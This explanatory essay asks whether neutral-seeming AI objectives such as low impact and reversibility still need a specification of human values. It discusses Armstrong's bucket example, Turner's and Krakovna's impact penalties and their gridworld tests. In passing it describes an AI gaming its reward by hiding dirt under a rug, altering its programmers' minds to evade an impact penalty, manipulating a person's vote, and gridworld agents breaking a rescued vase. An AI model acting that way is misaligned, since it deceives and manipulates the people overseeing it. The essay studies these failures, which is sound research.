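# Do neutral-seeming AI objectives still require a specification of human values?

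## The argument that neutral aims need human values

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the field works on value specification, which means stating or teaching what people care about, and how they trade one thing off against another, well enough for an AI to act on. Because this looks difficult, some researchers have proposed giving an AI a neutral-seeming objective instead, a simpler aim that makes no mention of human values, such as keeping its effects reversible, keeping people's options open or preserving diversity. Critics reply that nobody can turn such an aim into something a machine can follow without deciding which effects, options or differences matter, and that this decision draws on the human values these researchers wanted to avoid specifying. How much this objection weakens the proposal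 depends on how much knowledge of values the objective still requires.

### Why value specification looks hard

People value many things. The philosopher William Frankena listed what people in many cultures seem to want for its own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work that covers alignment, uses the list to argue that a machine given only one of these values could neglect the others, even those that seem to reduce to it. A little more freedom often makes people happier, but a very powerful machine that cared only about happiness would have better ways to produce it, such as filling the world with brains in a permanent state of maximum happiness.

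Patching the description helps less than one would hope, because each correction adds a fact about human wants that did not follow from the earlier ones. Suppose someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The person objects and supplies some examples, and the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. The person objects again, and it proposes a human in a convincing simulation. But the person wants relationships to be real, so the AI also needs a description of what a good relationship is.

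If values are like this, an almost complete description may be nearly worthless. In an Arbital example, a definition of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long. An AI working from 950 of those bytes might deliver none of the value instead of 95% of it, perhaps because the missing bytes required a conscious being to enjoy the good life. Nobody has measured human values in bytes, and the figure is only illustrative. The mechanism has better support. An optimizer ranks plans by the description it has, so it will give up anything the description omits whenever doing so gains a little more of something on the list. A stronger optimizer finds more of these trades, and a theorem on omitted attributes states conditions under which this must end badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization of an imperfect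 stand-in first raised and then lowered performance on the standard that mattered.

A more recent version of the fragility idea concerns whole futures. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best ones, and many that look advanced and full of good things fall far short. Here, the best future counts as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

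The values to be specified are also contested, and they change. Großmann separates deciding what an AI should aim at from finding out what people want, and adds that wants change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed formal statement of values is enough to keep an AI aligned as it grows more capable and meets new situations, but leaves room for a specification that stays open to revision. A review of 94 alignment papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), found that the field has under-examined what human values are.

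Language models have weakened part of this case. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones transparently and almost as well as an average person. People could therefore soon ask a successor about any outcome and treat its answers as a usable statement of human values. Barnett distinguishes this from the problem of getting an AI to care about the answers. A model can also answer ordinary questions sensibly and still make mistakes that a strong optimizer would find. But models have improved a great deal since 2023, and if Barnett is right, knowledge of human values is easier to obtain than the older arguments assumed. Needing some of that knowledge is then a less serious problem for a neutral-seeming objective, though there is also less reason to want such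 an objective.

### The minimalist hope

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes minimalist from maximalist conceptions of value alignment. Minimalist alignment means tying AI to some plausible scheme of value and avoiding unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment means aligning AI with the correct or best scheme of human values for a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel suspects that people will eventually have to go beyond the minimalist version, because an AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what they want.

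The hope behind neutral-seeming objectives is minimalist. In their purest form, they require even less than Gabriel's wording does, because they omit the plausible scheme. Victoria Krakovna, who researches the side effects of AI systems at DeepMind, described this work on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "minimalistic value alignment". Saying exactly what people want is hard, but it might be easier to capture a general heuristic, such as low impact, for avoiding what they don't want. An AI with that heuristic could do its job imperfectly without turning the Earth into paperclips.

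The broad aim is plausibly simpler to describe, just as a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library that holds one particular book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, applies this idea to side effects in Arbital's *Value-laden*. He suggests that a boundary around all effects might have a short description even though the boundary inside it, around the effects people care about, has a long one. Designers also have a practical reason to want a value-agnostic measure, one that uses no information about human values. They want a safeguard in case value specification goes wrong, and a safeguard that relied on the same specification would go wrong with it.

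### A robot, a vase and a rug

Many of these proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For a robot that vacuums a living room, the *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot and the dirt are and whether the vase on the floor is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as rolling forward. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to indicate success, such as one point for every patch of dirt its camera no longer detects. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot may meet. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run.

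None of this refers to the vase, so if the shortest way to the dirt runs through the vase, the policy with the highest reward breaks it. The camera is also a weak point. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that designers may check a cleaning robot only for visible dirt because fuller inspection costs too much. Such a robot could earn its points by pushing dirt under the rug.

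Instead of writing separate rules to protect the vase, the lamp and the cat, the designers could add a single impact penalty, which reduces the robot's reward according to how much the robot changes the world. This discourages the robot from breaking the vase without a specific rule about vases. But it also discourages the robot from removing dirt unless the designers exempt that change, which requires them to specify what people want changed.

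### The steps

The argument against neutral aims goes as follows:

1. An aim such as diversity is usable only through a measure, a procedure that gives each outcome a number.
2. A measure needs a coarse-graining, weights and often a baseline.
3. Different choices of these recommend different actions.
4. Only what people care about tells the good choices from the bad ones.
5. So whoever builds the measure must put knowledge of human values into it.

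Suppose the robot has to clear a shelf that holds a red atlas, a red cookbook and three novels with red, green and blue covers. It may keep three books, which should be as diverse as possible. The obvious measure of diversity counts the kinds of book that remain, so it needs a coarse-graining, a grouping of detailed states into classes whose members it treats as the same. With a grouping by subject, the robot keeps the atlas, the cookbook and one novel. With a grouping by colour, it can keep the three novels and discard the atlas. If the robot may keep only two books, the grouping by subject no longer determines which ones, and the designers need weights, numbers for how much each subject counts.

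The baseline is the state of the world with which the designers compare the robot's effects. Suppose the owner is about to give the cookbook away. If the baseline is the shelf as it stood this morning, her gift reduces diversity, and the robot has a reason to hide the book. There is no loss to prevent if the baseline is the shelf as it would have been with no robot in the house, because she would have given the book away anyway. The word "diversity" does not determine which baseline to use or how to group the books. Most people would group them by subject because they read books, but an interior decorator might not.

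Real systems raise the same difficulty. Großmann cites Bolukbasi and colleagues, who tried to remove gender bias from the numerical representations of words that computers learn from text. They deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" and kept the one between "queen" and "female". That is surely sensible, but they had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

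Designers can't avoid choosing which changes matter by penalizing every change. Armstrong (2019), in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, points out that every action is irreversible, by the second law of thermodynamics, and that its consequences spread across the cosmos at the speed of light. If the penalty counts how many things an action influences, every action gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the AI picks. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that an AI with a crude model of the world might behave cautiously in training, then stop being cautious once it learns enough physics to recognize that everything it does affects everything else.

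Measuring the size of changes instead of their number does not by itself separate a harmless change in the weather from a disaster. A butterfly flapping its wings may rearrange the whole atmosphere a year later, and so may a deliberate intervention that sends a hurricane into a city. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked Krakovna what distinguishes the two other than that people care about one of them.

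A penalty on all of an AI's effects also penalizes the effect the task is meant to produce. Under a naive penalty, an AI that cures cancer could kill other people to keep the death rate unchanged. The designers might then exempt whatever follows from success. But suppose the task is to paint all cars pink and the AI does it with self-replicating machines in the paint. The owners' surprise and the spread of the machines across the biosphere both follow from success. The designers want to allow the surprise and forbid the spread, and the most obvious difference is that the surprise is acceptable while the spread is terrible. Arbital leaves open whether some more abstract distinction could separate the two.

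### Value-laden concepts

Yudkowsky calls boundaries of this sort value-laden. Arbital defines a value-laden category as one that an agent could not reliably determine without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. "Important side effect" is an example. A cancer drug that raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5% probably hasn't had an important side effect, but one that raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's emotional life has. "Poison" is another example, since people who agree about every effect of vodka on the body may disagree about whether to call it a poison.

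An AI can still learn where such boundaries lie. What people count as poison is a fact about people, and a model trained on enough human writing will learn it. Yudkowsky argues that no amount of biological knowledge alone would reveal it. He also warns that an AI may misclassify cases unlike its examples. If it is taught that Alice and Bob are persons and that rocks and shoes are not, the simplest category that fits may group a cryonically frozen brain with the rocks.

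The fourth step of the argument is the most open to attack, because something other than human values might pick out the good measures. Armstrong tried to rule this out with a deliberately silly example. If a goal counts a yellow light in a certain room as an unimaginable disaster, then starting a nuclear war is the low-impact choice when the alternative is switching on the light. A measure that gives equal weight to every possible goal therefore cannot rate the war as high-impact and the light as harmless. In the discussion beneath Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that such formal impossibilities often matter little in practice. He argued that an AI that divides the world into natural categories would probably never treat the yellow-light goal as reasonable. Armstrong answered that somebody still has to define "reasonable".

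Shah's reply answers the yellow lights example. It is weaker against the cancer drug example, because thyroid hormone and serotonin are both natural categories but still differ in importance. Shah himself has held that a useful value-agnostic impact measure is impossible, and Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that she pretty much agrees, though neither has proved it.

### Some knowledge, or all of it?

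Two claims are easy to confuse here. The dependence claim is that a usable neutral-seeming objective needs some knowledge of human values. The equivalence claim is that it needs as much of that knowledge as full value specification does. If only the dependence claim is true, minimalists can still look for something more modest, a partial specification that covers some of what matters and leaves out the rest.

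Armstrong agrees that defining low impact depends on human values but denies that it requires a full specification of them. In his experience, deciding which features of the world count is much harder than the rest of the work on low impact, but "strictly easier" than writing down a complete set of good values. His evidence is that people with very different moral and political convictions would all tell a household robot to spare the vases and ignore the convection currents in the air. Krakovna is less sure that the task is easier. She thinks designers can bring preferences into an impact measure through its weights and how it represents the world, but concedes that learning those preferences may be no easier than learning values in general. Even then, she thinks a separate low-impact term might help by making the AI's reward easier for people to interpret.

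The argument for equivalence starts with a measure that correctly scores how good or bad every change is. An AI that pursued only a good score would be fully aligned, so building the measure must be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. This is true of a measure that accurate, but a penalty can work with much less. For example, it can protect vases without anyone having decided how many vases a clean floor is worth. The equivalence claim still has some force because such a penalty is fragile. If the list of protected things is incomplete, a strong optimizer can sacrifice whatever was left out, just as it could without the penalty. One remedy is to leave the remaining judgements to people. Arbital suggests an AI that lists the side effects of its plan in order of size and asks its operators about the large ones, which would make even an imperfect measure useful.

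The two claims need different evidence, and both must be tested for every neutral-seeming objective. To show dependence, it is enough to find two measures that fit the aim's wording equally well but recommend different actions, where only human preferences can determine which action is right. Showing equivalence requires evidence that the aim still fails with anything less than a full account of those preferences. Reversibility is a good aim to examine first because it sounds purely physical, but the example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool challenges that impression.

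## A bucket of water beside a pool: when is an action reversible?

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to get to the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the near edge, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest way across is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way.

Armstrong describes three cases in which the same kick is easy, hard or impossible to reverse. If the bucket held plain water and people care only about having roughly that much of it, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If a factory had balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring the exact balance will take a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that the bucket owner's husband took before he died, and the owner cares about those particular molecules, nobody can ever get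 them back.

So "reversible" has no definite meaning until someone supplies a coarse-graining, which groups detailed states into classes that count as the same. The kick is reversible if the robot can later reach, with acceptable effort, some state in the same class as the one before the kick. If the class is "the bucket is full", almost any bucketful will do. If it is "the bucket is full of water with this salinity", far fewer states qualify. If every detailed state had its own class, the kick and nearly every other action would be irreversible, while no action would be if all states shared one class. Physics determines how hard it is to return to a given class, but not which class people want to return to.

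### Why the robot can't always spare the bucket

Going round a single bucket is sensible, since it takes the robot only a few seconds. But Armstrong points out that an AI would never do anything if it avoided every action that could be a large and irreversible loss by the standards of some possible goal. For any action, someone can write down a goal that makes it a disaster, as with the yellow light. Even waiting is a disaster for some goals. *Simplified preferences needed* gives the example of a benevolent goal that counts the near future far more heavily than the distant future. By that standard, an AI that doesn't break out and improve the world immediately is letting thousands of people suffer.

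The robot must also be able to kick the bucket when there is an urgent reason, such as a fire at the other end of the pool, an example Krakovna gave in the comments on Armstrong's post. People might want to forbid, allow or require the kick, depending on the circumstances, and Armstrong argues that only their preferences distinguish these cases.

An impact penalty is milder and lets the robot kick the bucket if it gains enough by doing so. Krakovna proposed giving the penalty a low weight when the task is urgent, and Armstrong agreed that this weight can represent how much the contents of the bucket matter compared with the task.

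But no single weight can make the robot treat two buckets differently if the measure gives them the same score. Suppose the robot loses 5 points of reward by going around a bucket, and the measure scores kicking over either bucket as 1 unit of impact. If the weight is 3 points per unit, the robot kicks over both the plain water and the bath water. If the weight is 8, it goes around both. People would want it to kick over the plain water and spare the bath water.

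### Protecting people's power instead of the water

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on impact measures, thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. He agreed that it is very hard to work out from the world what affecting people as little as possible would mean, and argued that designers shouldn't try. His own proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an AI for changing its ability to pursue many different goals, and depends little on whether an action is literally reversible. Turner expected a reasonably farsighted robot with this penalty to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change most of those abilities. But he thought the worry about molecules missed the point, which was to stop an AI from taking away people's power, so that they could still get the AI to do what they want.

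Armstrong replied that randomly chosen goals for the world of the bucket and the pool might or might not depend on salt or on exact molecules. If some do, the robot may protect a bucket nobody cares about. If none do, it may kick one it should have protected.

Krakovna called the talk of reversibility and molecules a distraction from Armstrong's main objection, which she restated as a dilemma. If Turner's method uses information about human preferences to choose its goals, Turner and Armstrong agree. If it doesn't, the method may penalize kicking a treasured bucket as much as kicking a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also thought it cogent, but added that there was a deeper disagreement about what a measure needs to do.

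That disagreement limits what we can conclude from the bucket example. After losing the bath water, the owner can still switch the robot off or give it new instructions, which is the ability Turner wanted to protect. The example shows that a value-agnostic measure can permit losses that people mind very much, but not that it would let an AI take control of their lives.

Turner later developed the point by arguing that impact happens to agents and is not primarily a matter of how much the world changes. Jumbling up stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't matter to us. Turner also wrote that preserving objects matters because of what they mean to people. Armstrong could accept all of this, but the two differ over whether an AI can leave people's abilities intact without knowing what they care about.

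### Salt, energy and hurricanes

Other commenters tried to rank the buckets by physical or economic facts. Michael Cohen argued that for most goals, it doesn't matter which particular atoms are in the bucket. If the robot spills the water and then makes an identical mixture, almost nothing is lost for those goals except the cost of making it. The penalty would therefore be larger for mixtures that are more expensive or have more uses, and no information about human preferences would be needed. Cohen was very unsure that Turner's method works this way. Even if it does, the argument applies to the factory's water but not to the bath water, which is cheap to replace with an identical mixture and has no economic use.

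The meaning of "most goals" also depends on how someone samples the goals. Earlier that year, Krakovna had expected random goals to mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner answered that the real-world version of his method scores what the AI observes rather than states of the world, so different arrangements of molecules would not by themselves change what the AI does. But what the AI observes depends on its sensors. A robot that can't detect salt will treat the factory's water as plain water. Armstrong agreed with another commenter that leaving salt out of the system's vocabulary is already a partial choice about preferences, because nobody can then express a preference about salt. Matching the robot's senses to ours wouldn't be enough because, as Krakovna pointed out, people can't always perceive what matters to them, such as poisonous gas in a room.

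Donald Hobson suggested that people regard two situations as more different when the difference will have important consequences later. Suppose the bucket will supply a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salt is slightly wrong. The two kinds of water look alike now, but people would regard them as different because only one of them would make the reactor explode.

To make this precise without asking anyone what matters, Hobson proposed comparing states using descriptions that help predict the future. In an idealized solar system, the total energy never changes, so knowing it stays useful indefinitely. The positions and velocities of the few massive bodies are useful for a while. The velocities of random specks of dust are much less useful, and a scrambled code computed from the position of every object is useless within a second. The robot gets one hour to act and another hour to reverse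 what it did. Its action is reversible if something it could do in the second hour would bring all the useful descriptions close to what they would have been had it done nothing. Many useful descriptions include whether the reactor works, so the robot may tip out ordinary water but not the reactor's.

Hobson also offered a simpler rule, that the robot shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. This gives a value-free answer to Filan's question about the butterfly and the hurricane. The robot may move its elbow without knowing the effect on the weather, because the movement is about as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. If it works out that a particular twitch will cause a hurricane, it must not make that movement.

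Armstrong answered that people's ideas of "acceptably similar" don't match physical similarity. Someone who needs any liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the owner of the bath water will accept no substitute. Energy is an unreliable guide in other cases too. A steelworks uses a great deal of it every day, as its owners intend, but erasing the only recording of a dead parent's voice takes almost none. An AI might even exploit the difference between how large an action is physically and how much it matters to people. On AXRP, Krakovna described an AI that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits Charlie wants, because it has worked out that this will change how Charlie votes.

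A further problem, raised on Arbital, is that a rule counting only the effects the AI can foresee might let it release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. A more careful rule could count the expected number of victims without identifying them, but then the designers would have to tell the AI to count victims. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and wouldn't have been surprised if some version of it worked, or if none did. The proposal is most convincing for catastrophes that release a lot of energy, such as explosions and runaway nanomachines.

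### Some human preferences, but not all

Krakovna also suggested telling the buckets apart by giving some states or goals more weight than others. She added that the designers needn't define human preferences or ask anyone about them, since an AI can infer them from the state of the world when it starts. If a fragile vase is intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. She had already pointed to RLSP, a method that learns something close to an impact measure this way, without human input.

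Such a measure isn't value-agnostic, because it uses information about people's values even though nobody is asked for it. The bucket provides very little of that information. One commenter noted that people rarely leave precious things in cheap-looking containers, unattended and in someone's way. That reasonable inference would lead the robot to spill the bath water. Cohen suggested looking for evidence in behaviour more generally, by finding the high-level features of the world that people seem to be trying to influence and penalizing irreversible changes to them. This might protect the factory's water if the robot had seen the factory use such water before.

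Krakovna said that impact measures don't have to be value-agnostic, as long as they need less input about human preferences than learning human values in general would. Armstrong, who accepts the dependence claim but rejects the equivalence claim, replied that they were then "in full agreement" that a measure needs some human preferences, but not all of them. In the thread, Krakovna gives a condition for a useful measure but doesn't show that any measure meets it.

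### A safeguard with its own faults

Turner had argued for a value-agnostic measure in a 2018 list of requirements for impact measures, because a safeguard shouldn't share the errors of the AI's goal. He preferred to measure, for example, the share of initially reachable states that the AI can still reach, rather than using a neural network to estimate how much "bad change" has occurred between two states. He also wanted a definition of impact on which people and aliens could agree.

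It makes ordinary engineering sense to want an independent safeguard. Suppose an AI's goal is dangerously wrong one time in ten, and the safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in a hundred. If they have the same cause, both happen one time in ten and the safeguard adds nothing.

The argument is against shared errors, though, and a measure can use some knowledge of values without sharing all the errors in the AI's goal. Designers could write down a few facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people mind being poisoned, and keep them separate from whatever the AI learns about its task. A mistake about how much its owner likes a tidy room would then not affect the safeguard. Turner thought a measure could rely somewhat on a vaguely correct account of preferences, but warned that the measure would be wrong at least to the extent that the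 account was. He no longer endorses grading impact measures by that list, though he later gave the same reason for an independent safeguard.

### Yudkowsky's simple core

Yudkowsky's position lies between Turner's and Armstrong's. According to Arbital, the world can be described as a set of variables, and which of them people want an AI to leave alone is a value-laden question. A list of those variables would be long and fragile, and it would fail when the AI gained the ability to affect something nobody had listed. The low-impact approach is instead to build an AI that disturbs fewer variables of every kind. Yudkowsky hopes this idea has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, even if nobody can write it down.

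One attempt to write it down starts with a distance *d* between any two outcomes. If *o*₀ is the outcome when the AI does nothing and *o*ₚ the outcome when it follows policy *p*, the penalty is proportional to the expected value of *d*(*o*ₚ, *o*₀). Even with a good distance, the penalty has faults that have little to do with human values. An AI could reduce it by altering its programmers' minds so that they behave as if the AI had done nothing. Armstrong noticed another fault, which appears when two AIs are ready to do the same task. Each can reason that if it did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so its own impact is almost zero.

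The harder problem is to separate the effects that people want from the rest. Arbital considers a test that doesn't mention good or bad, in which an AI could avoid effects that most ways of doing its task don't have. Most ways of painting a car pink cause people to notice that it is pink, but only a few release self-replicating machines. In Armstrong's pool example, most ways of crossing leave the bucket standing, so kicking it over counts as an extra effect. The robot therefore has a reason to spare the bath water without knowing anything about the husband, but the same test would also make it detour around a bucket of plain water.

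The test also needs a method for counting the ways to do a task. Sometimes the typical result is not the one people want. If the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant, the AI should try hard to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting the plant down release some.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2022, in a list of design principles for a limited AI that he wrote as part of a work of fiction. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list; corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction, and dath ilan is the story's imaginary world. One principle is to search for solutions whose side effects would come with almost any ordinary way of doing the task. Yudkowsky warns that this is far easier to seem to name than to express in mathematics, because the AI builds its own model of the world and the designers must define "impact" before they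 know what concepts that model will contain. He still considers low impact worth having for anyone who can achieve it. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had invented this principle and most others of its kind. Unlike Armstrong, Yudkowsky in 2022 doubted whether anyone could define low impact in time.

### Shah's three requirements

In the 2018 discussion of Turner's proposal, Shah claimed that no impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic plan) and useful (the AI can still do worthwhile things) all at once. He said that he "certainly" hadn't proved this, and that his argument wasn't strong enough for everyone to adopt the belief. In March 2019 he made the milder claim that the three are hard to satisfy together, and said he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness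 and the other two.

Any two of the requirements are easy to meet together. For example, Shah described a penalty that forbids everything. Suppose an AI can earn at most 1 point for its task and earns 0 by doing nothing, and every other course of action carries a penalty of 2. Acting then leaves the AI with −1 at best, so it never acts. The penalty uses no information about values and makes the AI as safe as an idle machine, but also useless. Turner's list of requirements didn't clearly rule this out, since it didn't include a requirement that the AI be able to do anything.

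A penalty that is always zero is just as objective, but it leaves the AI as useful and as dangerous as it was before. To make the AI both safe and useful, the designers could set the penalty at 2 points for catastrophes and zero for everything else, if they could tell the AI which outcomes people would regard as catastrophes.

These cases show that a measure can meet any two of the requirements, but leave open whether one can meet all three. Such a measure must score every catastrophe above a cut-off and leave enough useful actions below it, without information about what people value. Shah doubted this was possible because people could have valued different things. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the best human players. If people had cared enormously about remaining the best at games, this would have been a catastrophe. A value-agnostic measure would still give AlphaGo the same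 score, so if it permits AlphaGo in our world, it would also permit that catastrophe.

That is a good argument against a measure that works for every set of values people might have had, but it doesn't rule out one that works for the values they actually have. Turner made roughly this reply. He argued that catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that a game-playing AI needn't do so, since its owners can switch it off. Human goals aren't of the kind that a single defeat at Go would ruin for ever. Another participant suggested that some are of that kind, such as the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people hold that goal so absolutely, but conceded that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations.

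Turner also challenged the critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact. One replied that the most likely bad future would arrive gradually. AI systems would make the world faster and more complicated, and people would come to depend on them until they no longer understood what was happening well enough to steer it. The same systems would be doing things people wanted, such as improving institutions and negotiating agreements, so it is hard to say how the bad outcome has a greater impact than the good one. Turner answered that each low-impact AI could change the world only by a small, bounded amount, and that a good measure would keep their combined impact from exceeding the sum of their individual limits. Enough small changes in the same direction could still produce the future the critic described.

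Whether a physical measure is enough depends largely on how strictly one reads "safe". If it means preventing sudden human extinction, almost everyone agrees on what to prevent, and the measure has some chance of catching it. If it includes preventing a slow loss of control, the measure has to separate welcome change from unwelcome change of about the same size. If it includes the bath water, Armstrong's example is enough to show that the measure fails. Shah wanted the strict reading because he assumed a very capable AI with the wrong goal, which would find any catastrophe the measure had missed.

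Turner later suggested his own trade-off, with low confidence. He thought designers might be able to have only two of three things: large effects, no prior choice of concepts for describing the world, and few or no assumptions about values. On that view, a value-agnostic AI can do small useful jobs, which is more than Shah expected, but for large ones it needs people's help, at least in describing the world. Looking back on his research later still, Turner wrote that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for artificial general intelligence. He thought it might one day help agents built on language models to check with people before taking drastic actions, though simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

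### Krakovna's position in 2021

In a May 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna shared Shah's doubts about value-agnostic measures. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she agreed with its conclusion. She also thought that making a measure value-agnostic was not all that important.

Human preferences would enter the measure through the AI's representation of the world, which she wanted to be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the representation has to separate green from red, but it can ignore the exact positions of the molecules in the vase. This requires less than a full specification of human values, because the same division works whether a person prefers red, prefers green or doesn't care. If the person doesn't care, though, the AI will protect a difference that doesn't matter.

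Designers who use a finer division therefore need to know less about any one person's preferences, but their AI will protect more things needlessly. The coarsest division that still works would group two states together only when people value them equally, and finding it would take nearly as much knowledge as learning the values themselves. With any division, the robot would still need weights or a reward to determine which changes are welcome, including when it should kick the bucket over.

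Krakovna hoped that an AI would learn suitable features while learning to do tasks for people. A household robot that often has to fetch particular objects should come to represent vases and their colours, and designers could then define the impact measure over those features. She hadn't tried to build this and didn't know how practical it would be. The method would probably protect vases, which come up in many household tasks, but it would protect the bath water only if the robot's experience had taught it to distinguish that water from other water. She also suggested setting the penalty's weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI begins to act, though she acknowledged that designers might lower it too far and miss the range in which the AI is both useful and careful.

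## Two impact penalties tested in small simulated worlds

Before the argument over the bucket, Krakovna and Turner had each written an impact penalty as a formula and tested it on simulated agents. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalized an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Neither formula mentions human values, but the researchers designed the worlds, the tasks and the scoring, and any of these can introduce information about values.

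### The formulas

A robot crossing a room may break a vase that it could have walked around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both kinds of damage are irreversible, but people want the robot to spare the vase and break the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out omelettes, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at every step instead:

total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

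Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has produced, *b* is the baseline, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *b*, and β is the weight on the penalty. Breaking the vase saves only a few steps, so even a modest penalty makes the detour the better choice. Making the omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but only because someone has already decided that omelettes are worth a lot.

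The measure *d* uses reachability, which is how surely and quickly an agent can get from one state to another. If the best route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is γ to the power *N*, where γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at 1, called undiscounted reachability, time doesn't matter, and a state scores 1 if the agent is certain to be able to reach it eventually and 0 if it never can.

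The simplest penalty is unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

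For each of the *n* states *y*, the formula computes how much reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The penalty is the average of these losses. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Turner's attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of goals. Each goal is a reward function *g*, which says how much reward every state would earn. If *V*(*s*; *g*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards by pursuing *g*, then for *m* such goals

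*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*m*) Σ |*V*(*b*; *g*) − *V*(*s*; *g*)|

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that both formulas have the same general form, Σ *w* × *f*(change in value), where *w* is a weight and *f* determines whether only losses or all changes count. Relative reachability gives each state the weight 1/*n*. Attainable utility preservation gives each goal on the designers' list the weight 1/*m* and every other goal a weight of zero. Equal weights involve a value judgment even though they look neutral, because they treat the loss of any one state, or of the means to any one listed goal, as being as bad as the loss of any other.

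### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent over 10,000 attempts, repeated the training 20 times, and scaled the results so that 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the behaviour they were worried about.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can step into the sushi's square, which knocks the dish off the belt, or take an equally short route that avoids the dish. An agent with no impact penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8.

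When the baseline was the starting state, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation made the agent take the diner's sushi, for a score of 0. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. The agent is penalized for that loss relative to the starting state, so it prevents the meal. The researchers then tried an inaction baseline, the state the world would have been in if the agent had never done anything. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal, and the scores were close to 1.

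Plain unreachability did well here even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent can never restore the starting arrangement. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artifact of the gridworld.

The inaction baseline caused a problem in another world, where the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off. Without any penalty, it lifted the vase off and left it there, scoring 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, it lifted the vase off, collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this when it penalized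 only losses of reachability, because the agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so rescuing it doesn't make any state unreachable.

A stepwise inaction baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase being destroyed three steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the researchers ran both versions of events forward and compared them at every step.

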